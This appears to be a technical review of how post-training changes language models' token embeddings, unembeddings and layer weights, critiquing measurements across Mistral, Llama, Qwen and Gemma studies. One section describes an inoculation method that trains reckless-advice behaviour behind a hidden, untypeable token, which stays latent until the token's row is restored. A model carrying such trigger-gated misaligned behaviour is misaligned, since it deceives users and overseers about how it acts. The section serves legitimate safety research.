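GPT-3.5, a weak judge by current standards, scored the test, and a single average score could miss changes in refusals, in rare languages or in how reliably the model ends its turn. Appendix G gives no cosine for TinyLlama, so the 0.986 figure covers only one model. The early Mistral chat format probably also made the test easier. It apparently marked the user's turn with a bracketed abbreviation that the tokenizer split into ordinary tokens, so the base model already had trained vectors for every piece.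 Many later models use dedicated chat-template tokens, and a base model's vectors for those may be close to untrained. Minixhofer and colleagues did not try putting the instruct model's token vectors into the base model, which would show whether those vectors produce any chat behaviour by themselves.

### Similarities between tokens in Llama 3

Another way to compare two models is to check whether the same pairs of tokens are similar in both. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) sampled 20,000 tokens, computed the cosine between every pair within each model, and correlated these roughly 200 million cosines across models. The method doesn't require shared coordinates, so it also works for models of different sizes.

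In the Llama 3 family, the correlation between a base model and its instruct version was always close to 1. Lee and colleagues compared tied models (1B and 3B) and untied ones (8B, 11B-Vision and 70B), and examined both matrices in the untied models. Between untied models of different sizes, the unembedding matrices correlated strongly but the embedding matrices did not, so low correlations are possible on this measure. Post-training therefore changes the relations between tokens in the embedding matrix much less than training a separate model of another size does.

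Individual rows can change considerably even when the correlation is near 1. Suppose a model's rows have 4,096 coordinates each, their pairwise cosines have a standard deviation of 0.05, and every row receives random noise 17% as long as the row. In so many dimensions the noise is almost perpendicular to every other row, so it changes a typical cosine by only 0.004. The correlation would be about 0.997. The result for Llama 3 is therefore compatible with movement as large as Mistral's.

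Changes to a few tokens would also be hard to detect. If 100 of the 20,000 sampled rows changed completely, this would affect only about 1% of the pairs. Llama 3's vocabulary has roughly 128,000 tokens, so any particular chat-template token had about a one in six chance of being sampled.

### Average weight differences

Several other comparisons average over much more than the vocabulary matrices. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, measured the gap between a base matrix W and an instruct matrix W′ as

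σ = Σ|W − W′| / (Σ|W| + Σ|W′|)

where each sum runs over all entries. For Llama 3.1 8B, an untied model, they report an average of 0.016, which is the source of the claim that its weights differ by less than 2%. Because the denominator adds up both models' weights, σ is about half the usual relative change, which would be around 3%.

Wu and colleagues do not say whether the average includes the vocabulary matrices, and the only matrix they plot is the key matrix of the first layer. Including the vocabulary matrices would change the average little, since they hold about 13% of this model's parameters. If they had moved twice as far as everything else, a per-weight average would rise from 0.016 to 0.018. The average is therefore good evidence about the model as a whole but almost none about its token vectors.

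Their main experiment does support the view that the two models remain compatible. They fine-tuned the base model on 2,000 examples and added the resulting weight update to the instruct model. This raised the average benchmark score for Qwen3-4B from 68.0 to 69.4, while directly fine-tuning the instruct model lowered it to 65.7. Direct fine-tuning did slightly better for Falcon3-10B and Yi-6B. Still, an update learned in one model would be unlikely to work in the other if post-training had substantially rearranged the coordinates.

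Smaller models can change much more. Müller (2024), in *Doing Pre-training Research on Instruction Models*, subtracted the weights of Llama-3.2-1B from those of its instruct version. The absolute differences summed to 17% of the sum of the absolute base weights. This covers all parameters, about a fifth of which are in the tied embedding table. On Wu and colleagues' scale, the change would be 0.086, more than five times their figure for the 8B model.

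*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) reports similar differences between models for the layers alone. The table gives all these figures as approximate relative changes.

| Model | Tied? | Weights compared | Reported figure | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | No | Embedding and unembedding rows | Average cosine 0.986 | 17% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | No | Layers | Frobenius ratio 0.006 | 0.6% |
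| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Not stated | σ = 0.016 | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Layers | Frobenius ratio 0.045 | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | All weights | Ratio of squared norms 0.027 | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 series | Yes | Layers | Frobenius ratio 0.110 to 0.156 | 11 to 16% |

The first two rows of the table describe different Mistral releases and use different measures, so they don't show that Mistral's token vectors moved thirty times as far as its layers. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* finds that the layers changed about ten times as much in v0.1 as in v0.3. As for the measures, an average cosine counts every token vector equally, while the Frobenius norm gives long vectors more weight. If a rare token has a very short vector, that vector can turn a long way and lower the average cosine with little effect on the Frobenius ratio.

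Tied and untied models are also hard to compare. The tied models are mostly small, and both Wu and colleagues and *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* find larger changes in small models. A larger change in a tied table could come from tying, size or a different training recipe.

### Almost every entry changes in Qwen2.5-0.5B

weightscope's *Model diff*, an automated report from a tool that compares model files, compares the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B with its instruct version and gives separate figures for the vocabulary matrix. The model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, with 151,936 rows of 896 numbers. The tool counts an entry as changed if it differs by more than one millionth between the two versions.

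| Part of the model | Entries changed |
|---|---|
| Embedding table, also used for output | 98.33% |
| MLP matrices | 97.79% |
| Attention matrices | 97.70% |

The largest change to any entry in the table was 0.019, about the same as the largest changes in the listed MLP matrices, which ranged from 0.012 to 0.021. The tool does not give an average change.

About 2.27 million entries in the table did not change. They could fill at most 2,531 complete rows, so at least 149,000 tokens have a new vector. This fits the prediction that in a tied model even tokens missing from the data drift. It is not a strict test, because Alibaba has not published the data, so outsiders cannot tell which tokens were absent.

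Very small changes can produce a count this high. The weights are in a 16-bit format, in which neighbouring values differ by 0.4 to 0.8% of the weight. For most weights, that step is larger than the tool's threshold of one millionth, so the tool counts even a one-step change. Shrinking the whole table by 1% would change nearly every entry but barely alter the direction of any row. The tool's automatic assessment, made with medium confidence, is that the instruct version looks like "a full retrain or independently trained model". Computing the cosine between the two tables would have prevented this mistake, since separately trained models have cosines near zero.

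### Singular vectors of the unembedding matrix

All the measures so far compare rows or entries. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, instead looked for the main directions of the unembedding matrix and asked which tokens lie along them. The singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum,

U = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

where each σᵢ is a singular value, each aᵢ is a left singular vector with one number per token, and each bᵢ is a direction in the space of hidden states. If the hidden state points along bᵢ, the logits are proportional to aᵢ, and the tokens with the highest numbers in aᵢ get the highest scores.

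For each of the first 30 singular vectors, Miyashita listed the 20 tokens with the highest values and computed the average cosine between their rows, which the paper calls the Vocabulary Cluster Score. Some lists are easy to interpret, such as one of French plural adjectives in Gemma-2-2B and several of Korean characters in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the results apply to both.

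Miyashita then compared base and instruct versions. In Gemma-2-2B, the lists were the same and every score changed by less than 0.003. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several lists changed completely. Lists of punctuation and brackets became lists of Turkish, Korean and English words in the instruct model, and the score of the second singular vector fell from 0.33 to 0.23. Miyashita concludes that post-training left Gemma's matrix unmodified and reassigned parts of Qwen's from symbols to conversational words.

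The scores alone are weak evidence that Gemma's matrix did not change. Adding random noise to each row, with 5% of the row's length, would reduce the cosines between rows by about 0.25%, so Gemma's highest score, 0.88, would fall by only 0.002.

The reading of Qwen has a more serious problem, because singular vectors can change completely when the matrix hardly changes at all.

### Two ways to get a new list of tokens

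One reason is that the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. Replacing aᵢ and bᵢ with −aᵢ and −bᵢ leaves their product, and so the matrix, unchanged. The sign depends on details of the numerical algorithm. Miyashita's code takes only the highest numbers in aᵢ, so it lists the tokens at just one end of each direction. If the sign flips, the code lists the tokens at the other end instead, and the score changes because it describes different tokens.

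The other reason is that singular vectors with nearly equal singular values are unstable. A small change to the matrix can rotate them into each other or swap their order. The table shows both effects for an unembedding matrix with four tokens ("ev" is Turkish for "house") and two coordinates.

| Token | Original row | First singular vector | Same vector, sign flipped | Row after a small update | New first singular vector |
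|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | (1.01, 0.99) | 0.5 | −0.5 | (0.99, 1.01) | 0.5 |
| ) | (1.01, −0.99) | 0.5 | −0.5 | (0.99, −1.01) | −0.5 |
| ev | (−1.01, 0.99) | −0.5 | 0.5 | (−0.99, 1.01) | 0.5 |
| house | (−1.01, −0.99) | −0.5 | 0.5 | (−0.99, −1.01) | −0.5 |
| **Top two tokens** | | **( and )** | **ev and house** | | **( and ev** |

Flipping the sign of a singular vector turns a list of brackets into a list of words in two languages, although the matrix has not changed. The update in the last two columns moves every entry by 0.02, a relative change of 2%, and each row keeps a cosine of 0.9998 with its old version. The singular values stay at 2.02 and 1.98, but the two singular vectors swap order, so the new first vector is at a right angle to the old one. Halfway through the update, both singular values equal 2, and any two perpendicular directions in the plane of the two vectors would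 be equally valid singular vectors.

Unchanged singular values therefore do not show that the singular vectors are unchanged or that the update was small. *GRRR* (2026) finds that post-training barely changes the singular values of the layer matrices, even when the update is large. Altaf's random updates likewise left the effective rank within 0.5% of its original value in seven base and instruct pairs.

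### Does this explain the result for Qwen?

Qwen2.5-1.5B is a model in which such reordering could easily happen. Its largest singular value is 135.43, but the next 19 lie between 22.88 and 14.31, with an average gap of 0.48. The Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result on how perturbations affect such vectors, limits the rotation of a singular vector to roughly

sin θ ≤ ‖update‖ / gap

where the norm is the largest singular value of the update. Miyashita cites this theorem to explain why post-training should leave the main singular vectors mostly in place. The argument works for the first vector, which has a gap of 112.55 below it. For the others the gap is so small that the theorem guarantees very little.

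Miyashita's argument also assumes that post-training updates are sparse, but in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a smaller model from the same family, 98% of the weights changed.

Whether a realistic update can rotate or reorder Qwen's singular vectors depends on how concentrated it is. The singular values that Miyashita reports imply that the Frobenius norm of Qwen's matrix is at least 150, so an update of 1% would have a norm of at least 1.5. If an update with a norm of 1.5 were random noise, it would be spread over many directions, and its largest singular value would be about 0.04, too small to disturb gaps of 0.48 between singular values. Real updates can be much more concentrated. In Han and colleagues' Korean experiment, for example, one direction held at least 66% of the squared change in the absent tokens. With that concentration, an update with a norm of 1.5 would have a largest singular value of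 about 1.2, which could rotate or reorder several of Qwen's singular vectors if it happened to act on them, though their signs could flip even if it did not.

The fall in Qwen's score from 0.33 to 0.23 is inconclusive because the score depends heavily on which tokens are in the list. For the first singular vector of GPT-OSS-120B, Miyashita gives 0.30 in the main text and 0.41 in the appendix, apparently because the appendix uses 15 tokens instead of 20. This difference is as large as the one in Qwen, even though both scores describe the same model with no training in between.

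The published evidence does not show that post-training rearranged Qwen's vocabulary. It may have, but flipping or reordering the singular vectors would also produce lists like these. Gemma is more informative because its 12th and 13th singular values, 39.01 and 38.86, are closer together than most of Qwen's, yet their token lists did not change. An update concentrated on those directions would probably have mixed them, so post-training must have had very little effect there.

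### Comparing subspaces

A better test would compare whole groups of singular vectors. Take the first k left singular vectors of the base matrix, a₁ to aₖ, and of the instruct matrix, a′₁ to a′ₖ, and compute

overlap = (1/k) Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ · a′ⱼ)²

with both sums running from 1 to k. The overlap is 1 if the two groups span the same subspace and about k/V if they are unrelated. Flipping signs, changing the order or rotating vectors within a group has no effect on it. In the four-token example, the overlap is 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2, which correctly shows that the two leading directions traded places and that nothing else happened.

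For Qwen2.5-1.5B, one could compute the overlap for every k up to about 30. Two unrelated groups of 20 vectors would have an overlap of roughly 0.0001. An overlap near 1 at k = 20, with low values for individual vectors, would mean that the new lists come from relabelling. An overlap well below 1 would indicate a real rearrangement if it were also well below the overlap after a random update of the same size. The overlap could fall somewhat even without a real rearrangement, because the 20th and 21st vectors may trade places, so it would help to choose values of k where the gap to the next singular value is relatively large.

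The same calculation with the vectors b₁ to bₖ would show whether the important directions for hidden states changed. A simpler check is to compute the cosine between the old and new rows of each bracket token in the base model's list. If those cosines are all above 0.99, post-training has barely changed the directions of those rows.

*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) compares singular vectors before and after post-training in the "output projection heads", which seems to mean the unembedding matrix. It finds that post-training disturbs this part more than others but preserves most of its subspaces. This makes a wholesale rearrangement in Qwen less likely, but a particular group of tokens could still have been rearranged.

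### Objectionable words in Qwen

Miyashita also found lists in Qwen2.5-1.5B containing words that the paper describes as too offensive to print. They appear in both the base and the instruct model with similar scores, and neither Gemma-2-2B nor GPT-OSS-120B has comparable lists. The problems with sign and order matter less here, because they can make a list disappear but are unlikely to make the same list appear in two models by accident. The groupings therefore probably formed before post-training and survived it.

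It is less clear what these groups mean in practice. The scores are below 0.20, so the groups are loose, and other researchers cannot easily check the scores because the word lists are not public. Miyashita infers from the words' place among the leading singular vectors that they were common in the pretraining data, but does not test this. A grouping in the unembedding matrix also determines only which words would score highly for certain hidden states. Post-training can stop a model from using those words without moving their rows, by changing the layers so that such hidden states rarely occur.

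## Which tokens change most, and does it matter?

An average over the whole vocabulary can obscure large changes in a few tokens. Chat-template tokens are the most likely to change a lot, because post-training puts them in every conversation and the base model may never have seen them. Tokens that post-training never uses are also informative, because any change in their rows is a side effect.

### Chat markers that start untrained

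Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, report an extreme case in Nemotron-LD-8B-Base, an NVIDIA model that can generate text either left to right or by diffusion, which fills in masked positions in a flexible order. The base model's embedding rows for the two markers that open and close a turn are exactly zero. NVIDIA built the model from Ministral 3, where these two token IDs belong to an image marker and to padding, and trained the rows only at the instruct stage.

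Both markers are therefore the same zero vector in the base model. When a prompt uses the chat template, the model writes out the role labels as ordinary text and repeats them. It can still answer mathematics questions, but it does much worse on code and on following instructions. The cosine between a zero row and its trained version is undefined, and the relative change is infinite, so a comparison of two models has to count these rows separately.

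Qin and colleagues then took the weight update that turns Ministral 3's base model into its instruct version and added it to the Nemotron base model, leaving the two zero rows unchanged. On 20 instruction-following prompts in Nemotron's template, 12 answers got stuck in a loop and the model scored 17.9. In Ministral's format, whose markers have trained rows, one answer looped and the model scored 60.8. The zero rows probably explain part of this gap. However, the update came from a model that had learned Ministral's format, so the combined model might have done worse with Nemotron's template even if the rows had been well trained.

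Some base models have already learned their chat template because their developers included chat-formatted text in pretraining, so post-training has less to change. Models in the same family can differ in this respect. The 3-billion-parameter Nemotron-LD base model, for example, has nonzero rows for the same two markers.

The same vocabulary position can also hold different tokens before and after post-training. In the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3, positions 34 and 35 hold the markers for the start and end of reasoning in the base model but placeholders in the instruct model. Anyone who ranks rows by how much they changed should first check that each row represents the same token in both models.

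### Untrained rows in Laguna M.1

Untrained rows can also disturb the rest of the network. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding models whose vocabularies contained special tokens for assistant turns, reasoning and tool calls. Poolside gave these tokens random embeddings before pretraining but didn't use them until mid-training. This stage used about 60 billion tokens of chat, reasoning and coding data, and Poolside counts it as part of post-training.

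The smaller model, XS.2 (33 billion parameters), trained normally. In M.1 (226 billion), the mismatch between the random and trained embeddings caused sudden jumps in the gradients and "dead experts". Both models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many parallel MLP blocks, called experts. An expert is dead when it no longer receives tokens.

Poolside fixed this in two steps. It first set each new token's embedding to the average of the embeddings of the pieces that spell it. The marker that opens a reasoning block is spelled with three pieces. If their embeddings have equal length and are at right angles to each other, the average is 58% as long as each one and has a cosine of 0.58 with it. The new embedding therefore starts among the trained ones, although it is rather short.

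Poolside then trained only the embedding and unembedding matrices for 100 warm-up steps. This let the new rows adapt to the rest of the network before its other layers began to change. The rows of ordinary tokens could move too, since the softmax gives every unembedding row a gradient.

Poolside found that this gave the most stable training and the fewest tool-call formatting errors, but it gives no figures. It also does not explain why only M.1 had the problem. Untrained rows can be harmful, but we can't tell from this case when they will be, because the two models differ in architecture and pretraining data as well as size.

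### Swapping the 50 most changed rows

The most direct test of whether a few changed tokens matter comes from a method for teaching new documents to an instruct model. Further pretraining on raw text damages a model's ability to follow instructions. Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, therefore train a LoRA adapter on the base model and add it to the instruct model afterwards:

θ = θ_instruct + α Δ

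where Δ is the weight update that the adapter learned and α is a scale factor between 0 and 1.

An adapter trained on the base model learns to work with that model's token vectors, but in use it receives the instruct model's. Bhushan and colleagues noticed that some tokens have very different vectors in the two models, often tokens that developers introduced in instruction tuning, such as Mistral's instruction markers. Their training data also included questions and answers with a system prompt, which can contain special tokens that weren't in the base model's training data. They therefore replaced the base model's embedding matrix with the instruct model's before training the adapter, and did the same with the unembedding matrix if it was separate.

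The final model has the instruct model's token vectors with or without this swap, so the experiment tests which vectors the adapter should see in training. Unlike the whole-matrix swap by Minixhofer and colleagues, it does not test whether the instruct model needs its own vectors.

To find out which tokens were responsible, they ranked all tokens by the distance between their two vectors,

dᵢ = ‖wᵢ(instruct) − wᵢ(base)‖

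and swapped only some of the rows. One version swapped just the 50 tokens with the largest distances, and another swapped all tokens except those 50. A second pair of versions used a larger group of changed tokens, which they chose with a cumulative threshold of 0.9.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on 313 questions about an IBM technical manual. The model answered each question once from memory and once with five retrieved passages. The last column covers the questions whose answers were not in the retrieved passages.

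| Instruct vectors used while training the adapter | From memory | With passages | Answer not in passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 73.8 | 86.6 | 79.3 |
| 50 most changed | 74.1 | 87.2 | 77.8 |
| Most changed, threshold 0.9 | 74.1 | 84.7 | 76.3 |
| All except the 50 most changed | 72.5 | 83.4 | 71.9 |
| All except the threshold group | 73.5 | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| None | 72.8 | 84.6 | 73.1 |
| *Instruct model without an adapter* | *53.7* | *71.8* | *54.2* |

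Swapping only the rows for the 50 most changed tokens, out of about 33,000, did as well as swapping every row. Swapping all the rows except those 50 did no better than swapping none. Bhushan and colleagues conclude that these 50 tokens account for most of the benefit.

The differences are small, though. Judging from the percentages, the last column covers 135 questions, so 77.8% against 71.9% means 105 correct answers against 97. Each percentage then has a standard error of 3.5 to 4 points. The paper gives errors of about 2.4 points for this column, which would be right if the column covered all 313 questions. The order of the results also looks partly random. The larger threshold group did worse than the top 50 alone, and swapping all but the top 50 did slightly worse than swapping nothing. Bhushan and colleagues suggest that mixing vectors from two models makes the embedding layer inconsistent,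 but chance would also explain these gaps.

Even the full swap accounts for only part of the adapter's benefit. When the passages lacked the answer, the adapter raised accuracy from 54% to 73% without the swap, and the swap added another 6 percentage points.

The swap had its clearest effect on a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. Answering from memory, it got 25.4% right with the full swap and 11.8% without it, a gap several times the standard error. The unmodified instruct model got 18.4%, so the adapter trained with the base model's vectors made it worse. With retrieved passages, the scores were closer, at 48.9% with the swap and 46.4% without it. Qwen3-0.6B ties its embedding and unembedding matrices, so the swap changed the output scores as well as the input. Bhushan and colleagues tested the 50 rows only on Mistral, so it is unknown whether a few tokens caused the gap in Qwen.

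They also do not list the 50 tokens. Chat markers are a reasonable guess, since a marker whose vector grows from almost zero to a normal length moves a large distance. But distance, like the Frobenius norm, gives more weight to tokens with long vectors, so ranking by cosine could produce a different list.

### Unused tokens

In an untied model, the embedding row of a token that never occurs in post-training gets no gradient, so its direction should stay exactly the same. Qin and colleagues provide a test of this with Qwen2.5-7B, an untied model whose embedding matrix has some rows beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary, which no text can use. These rows are identical in the base and instruct models, so weight decay must have been absent or too weak to survive rounding to 16 bits. In Qwen3-8B, also untied, the corresponding rows changed slightly.

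In a tied model, the output gradient also updates such rows. Gemma 3 is tied, and Google reserved 99 tokens in its vocabulary of 262,144 for later use. Lazić and colleagues computed the average cosine similarity among the rows of these unused tokens, and among those of 100 random ordinary tokens, before and after instruction tuning.

| Gemma 3 model | Unused, before | Unused, after | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after |
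|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 4B | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 12B | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 27B | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Pretraining made the unused tokens much more alike than ordinary ones. Instruction tuning did not increase this similarity in any of the four models, and clearly reduced it in the three larger ones.

At first sight this contradicts the contraction lemma of Lazić and colleagues, by which the rows of absent tokens approach each other. But the lemma is about distances, and a cosine can fall while a distance stays the same. Suppose that each unused row is the sum of a part c that all of them share and an individual part dᵢ, and that the individual parts have equal length and are at right angles to c and to each other. Then

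cosine = ‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖d‖²)  and  distance = √2 ‖d‖

In the 4B model, shortening the shared part by 19% would lower the cosine from 0.43 to 0.33 without changing the distance between any two rows, so the cosines cannot show whether the rows contracted. The lemma also predicts very little contraction over a run as short as post-training, so even measuring the distances directly might not show whether it happened.

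The results are harder to reconcile with absent tokens drifting together away from the average hidden state. Pretraining should already have given the unused rows a shared component in that direction, and post-training should lengthen it and raise the cosines, but they fell. Weight decay cannot explain the fall, because it shrinks the shared and individual components by the same factor, which leaves the cosines unchanged.

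Reinforcement learning may explain this, because a negative advantage reverses the push on absent tokens. The reversed push can shorten the part their rows share and widen the gap between two rows, since the row of the more probable token moves further. Alternatively, the released base model may not be the exact checkpoint from which Google started post-training. Altaf found such a mismatch for a version of OLMo 2. Measuring the length of each unused row and its cosine with the same row in the released base model would help distinguish these explanations.

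### Rare tokens in Gemma 3

Other evidence from Gemma 3 does fit a shared drift. Lazić and colleagues divided each matrix by its Frobenius norm and compared the singular values before and after instruction tuning. The two largest of these normalized values increased in the 1B, 4B and 12B models, and the largest increased in the 27B model. The change was strongest in the 1B model. One would expect this pattern if many rows moved in the same direction.

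The 1B model is also the only one in which the ordinary tokens became more alike. Their average cosine rose from 0.06 to 0.09, though part of the rise could be chance because the sample has only 100 tokens.

Lazić and colleagues also found tokens in the 1B model whose cosines rose. Many were HTML tags or symbols from non-Latin scripts, which instruction data may rarely contain. For example, the cosine between a closing heading tag and a string of punctuation from HTML code rose from −0.044 to 0.273. If both rows had length 1 and moved by the same vector, that vector was at least 0.26 long, even if it pointed midway between them. This is a large movement for tokens that may have rarely appeared in training.

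However, 262,144 tokens form about 34 billion pairs, so a search for pairs whose cosines rose will always find some. Lazić and colleagues also could not check whether these tokens were missing from the data. A better test would pick tokens in advance that are rare in a public instruction dataset and compare them with common ones.

It is also unclear why the rows of rare tokens move together when those of unused tokens do not. The optimiser may be part of the reason. A model never trained to produce a token may assign it such a low probability that its gradient falls below Adam's ε, which would leave its row almost still. A rare token has a higher probability, so its row could take nearly full steps. This would explain why the unused rows did not drift with the rare ones, but not why the cosines of the unused rows fell.

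Lazić and colleagues suspect that the added similarity between rare tokens does little harm. However, they found that the 1B instruct model learned more slowly when they fine-tuned it on logic problems whose variables were named with unused tokens. It took about 5,000 steps to reach about 90% accuracy, compared with under 500 when the names were adjectives or letters.

The similarity between the unused rows may be the cause, since a model can easily confuse variables whose vectors are nearly the same. But the layers also were not trained on unused tokens, and that alone could slow learning. Giving the unused tokens random, clearly different rows before fine-tuning would separate the two explanations.

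### Does a token's effect lie in its row?

The distance a row has moved is a useful guide only if large movements go with large effects on behaviour. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) ran an experiment that separates distance from effect. They wanted to fine-tune a model on data that contains a bad habit, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, without the model showing that habit in normal use.

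An existing method, inoculation prompting, puts an instruction such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice." before every bad example in training. The model then tends to show the habit only when that instruction is present, but any user can type it. Africa and Holmes replaced the instruction with a new token that no user can type. The procedure has three steps:

1. Add an embedding row and an unembedding row for the new token, both copied from the word "thing". Freeze the rest of the model and train these rows on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the habit.
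2. Freeze the new rows and fine-tune the model with LoRA, using the token as the system prompt for every bad example. Half of the training examples are good ones without the token.
3. Delete the new rows before releasing the model.

Africa and Holmes did this with Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. When Qwen had trained with the English instruction, typing that instruction made 32% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When it had trained with the new token instead, typing the English instruction made only 0.1% misaligned. The model had still learned the misaligned behavior, which returned when they restored the deleted row.

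Most of the token's effect came from the second step, when its rows could not change. Africa and Holmes measured how far the token shifts a model's preference from a safe answer to a reckless one. They reported the shift in nats, each of which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7. In the original Qwen, with only the new rows added, the token shifted the preference by 0.6 to 1.6 nats, compared with 4 to 14 for the English instruction. After fine-tuning, the token shifted it by 32 to 72 nats across the three models.

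They also compared the position of the row with the position of the hidden state it produces. They ran the model with the token and with about 1,040 prompts that a user could type. Isolation in the table is the distance from the token's hidden state to the nearest typed prompt's state, divided by the typical distance between neighbouring typed states. The table's second column gives the share of ordinary tokens that have a closer neighbour in the embedding matrix than the trained rows do, as a range over the trained rows for different tasks.

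| Model | Ordinary tokens with a closer neighbour | Isolation before fine-tuning | Isolation after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 19 to 97% | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| Gemma | 66 to 78% | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| OLMo | 2 to 6% | 1.3 | 22.4 |

Africa and Holmes found no link between a row's distance from the vocabulary and the isolation of its hidden state. After fine-tuning, 95% of typed prompts had an isolation below about 2. OLMo's trained rows stayed close to "thing", with cosines of 0.75 to 0.80, yet its token produced by far the most unusual hidden state. A random row further from the vocabulary than any trained row produced a state at the edge of those from typed prompts. The separation was absent in the first layer they sampled and appeared between 15 and 40% of the way through the network.

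The layers produce the habit, but the content of the row still helps determine which inputs trigger it. When Africa and Holmes skipped the first step and left the new row as a copy of "thing", typing "thing" brought the habit back in Qwen almost as strongly as the new token itself. With a random row, typing the letter "z" brought part of it back. After the full procedure, neither input triggered it.

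Ordinary chat markers can also have strong effects through the hidden states. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) decomposed the hidden states of instruct models into separate features and strengthened those that respond to chat-template tokens. A moderate increase improved the answers to a set of 1,010 instructions, while a large one made them repetitive. This experiment changed only activations, and Africa and Holmes froze the new rows during fine-tuning, so all later learning happened in the layers. In full post-training, both the rows and the layers can change, and a chat marker's row might then account for more of the marker's effect.

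## Does post-training change the layers in between more than the vocabulary matrices?

Most of a large model's parameters are in the attention and MLP matrices of its layers, and researchers have studied how post-training changes these much more closely than how it changes the vocabulary matrices. The few direct comparisons suggest that reinforcement learning changes the layers more than either vocabulary matrix. After SFT, the embedding matrix also seems to change less than the layers, but the unembedding matrix may not.

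### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after each stage of post-training, counting a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. In their main set of models, reinforcement learning and preference training left 68.5 to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6 to 15%. Similar proportions of weights changed in every layer and every type of matrix, except that the normalisation factors hardly changed. Neither the main results nor the appendices give separate figures for the vocabulary matrices.

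The training data seemed to matter more than the algorithm. SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own correct answers changed 9% of its weights. DPO on responses unlike the model's own changed about 93%. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a model needs to change less when it learns from text it could have generated.

### Updates lost to rounding

Many of the unchanged weights did receive updates, but these were so small that rounding to bf16 erased them. The gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers grows with their size. Between 1/64 and 1/32 the gap is 0.000122, so a weight near 0.02 rounds back to its old value if it changes by less than half that, or 0.000061.

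When a weight's gradient is steady, Adam moves the weight by about the learning rate at each step. The table shows how many such steps it takes to change the stored value.

| Weight | Gap between bf16 numbers | Steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ | Steps at 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.000015 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.000122 | 62 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 0.000977 | 489 | 49 |

Real gradients often change sign, so the true numbers are higher. Training code usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small updates can add up, and rounds it to bf16 for each pass through the model.

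In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with reinforcement learning at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bf16 value. A prediction based only on the sizes of the weights was that 95 to 98% would stay the same. Nearly all the unchanged weights were therefore still receiving a training signal.

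The fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ also inflates the count of unchanged weights. Below about 0.002 in magnitude, neighbouring bf16 numbers are less than 10⁻⁵ apart, so a weight can move to the next number and still count as unchanged. Lowering the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ reduced the unchanged share from 81% to 52% in one of the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead counts every change in a weight's stored value. It reports that 36 to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% after SFT. For the mathematics model DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, it reports 53.8% unchanged, while *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.4% using the fixed tolerance.

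Most of the sparsity disappears without rounding. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that more updates exceeded the rounding threshold, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which it mostly disappeared with 32-bit weights. But rounding alone does not explain why reinforcement learning and SFT differ, since both use bf16. They differ because reinforcement learning makes smaller updates, partly through lower learning rates. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, training became unstable at learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

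The lost updates also slow learning. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning at low learning rates is slower in bf16 than in fp16, a 16-bit format with three more significant bits. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that small updates are preserved on average, closes the gap.

Rounding can even change an update's direction. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) reports a cosine of only 0.26 between a small LoRA update and the change left in the weights after merging the update and storing the result in bf16. The difference between two released models' weights can therefore misrepresent a small update.

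### Does reinforcement learning favour certain weights?

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding only makes a deeper pattern visible. They compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that both had changed by the number that either had changed. In the query matrix of one layer, this overlap averaged 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. The changed weights tended to be small and to fall outside the "principal weights", the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of the matrix.

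Rounding alone would produce at least some of this pattern. Storable values are closer together near zero, so any training run changes small weights more easily, and two runs from the same model will tend to change some of the same weights.

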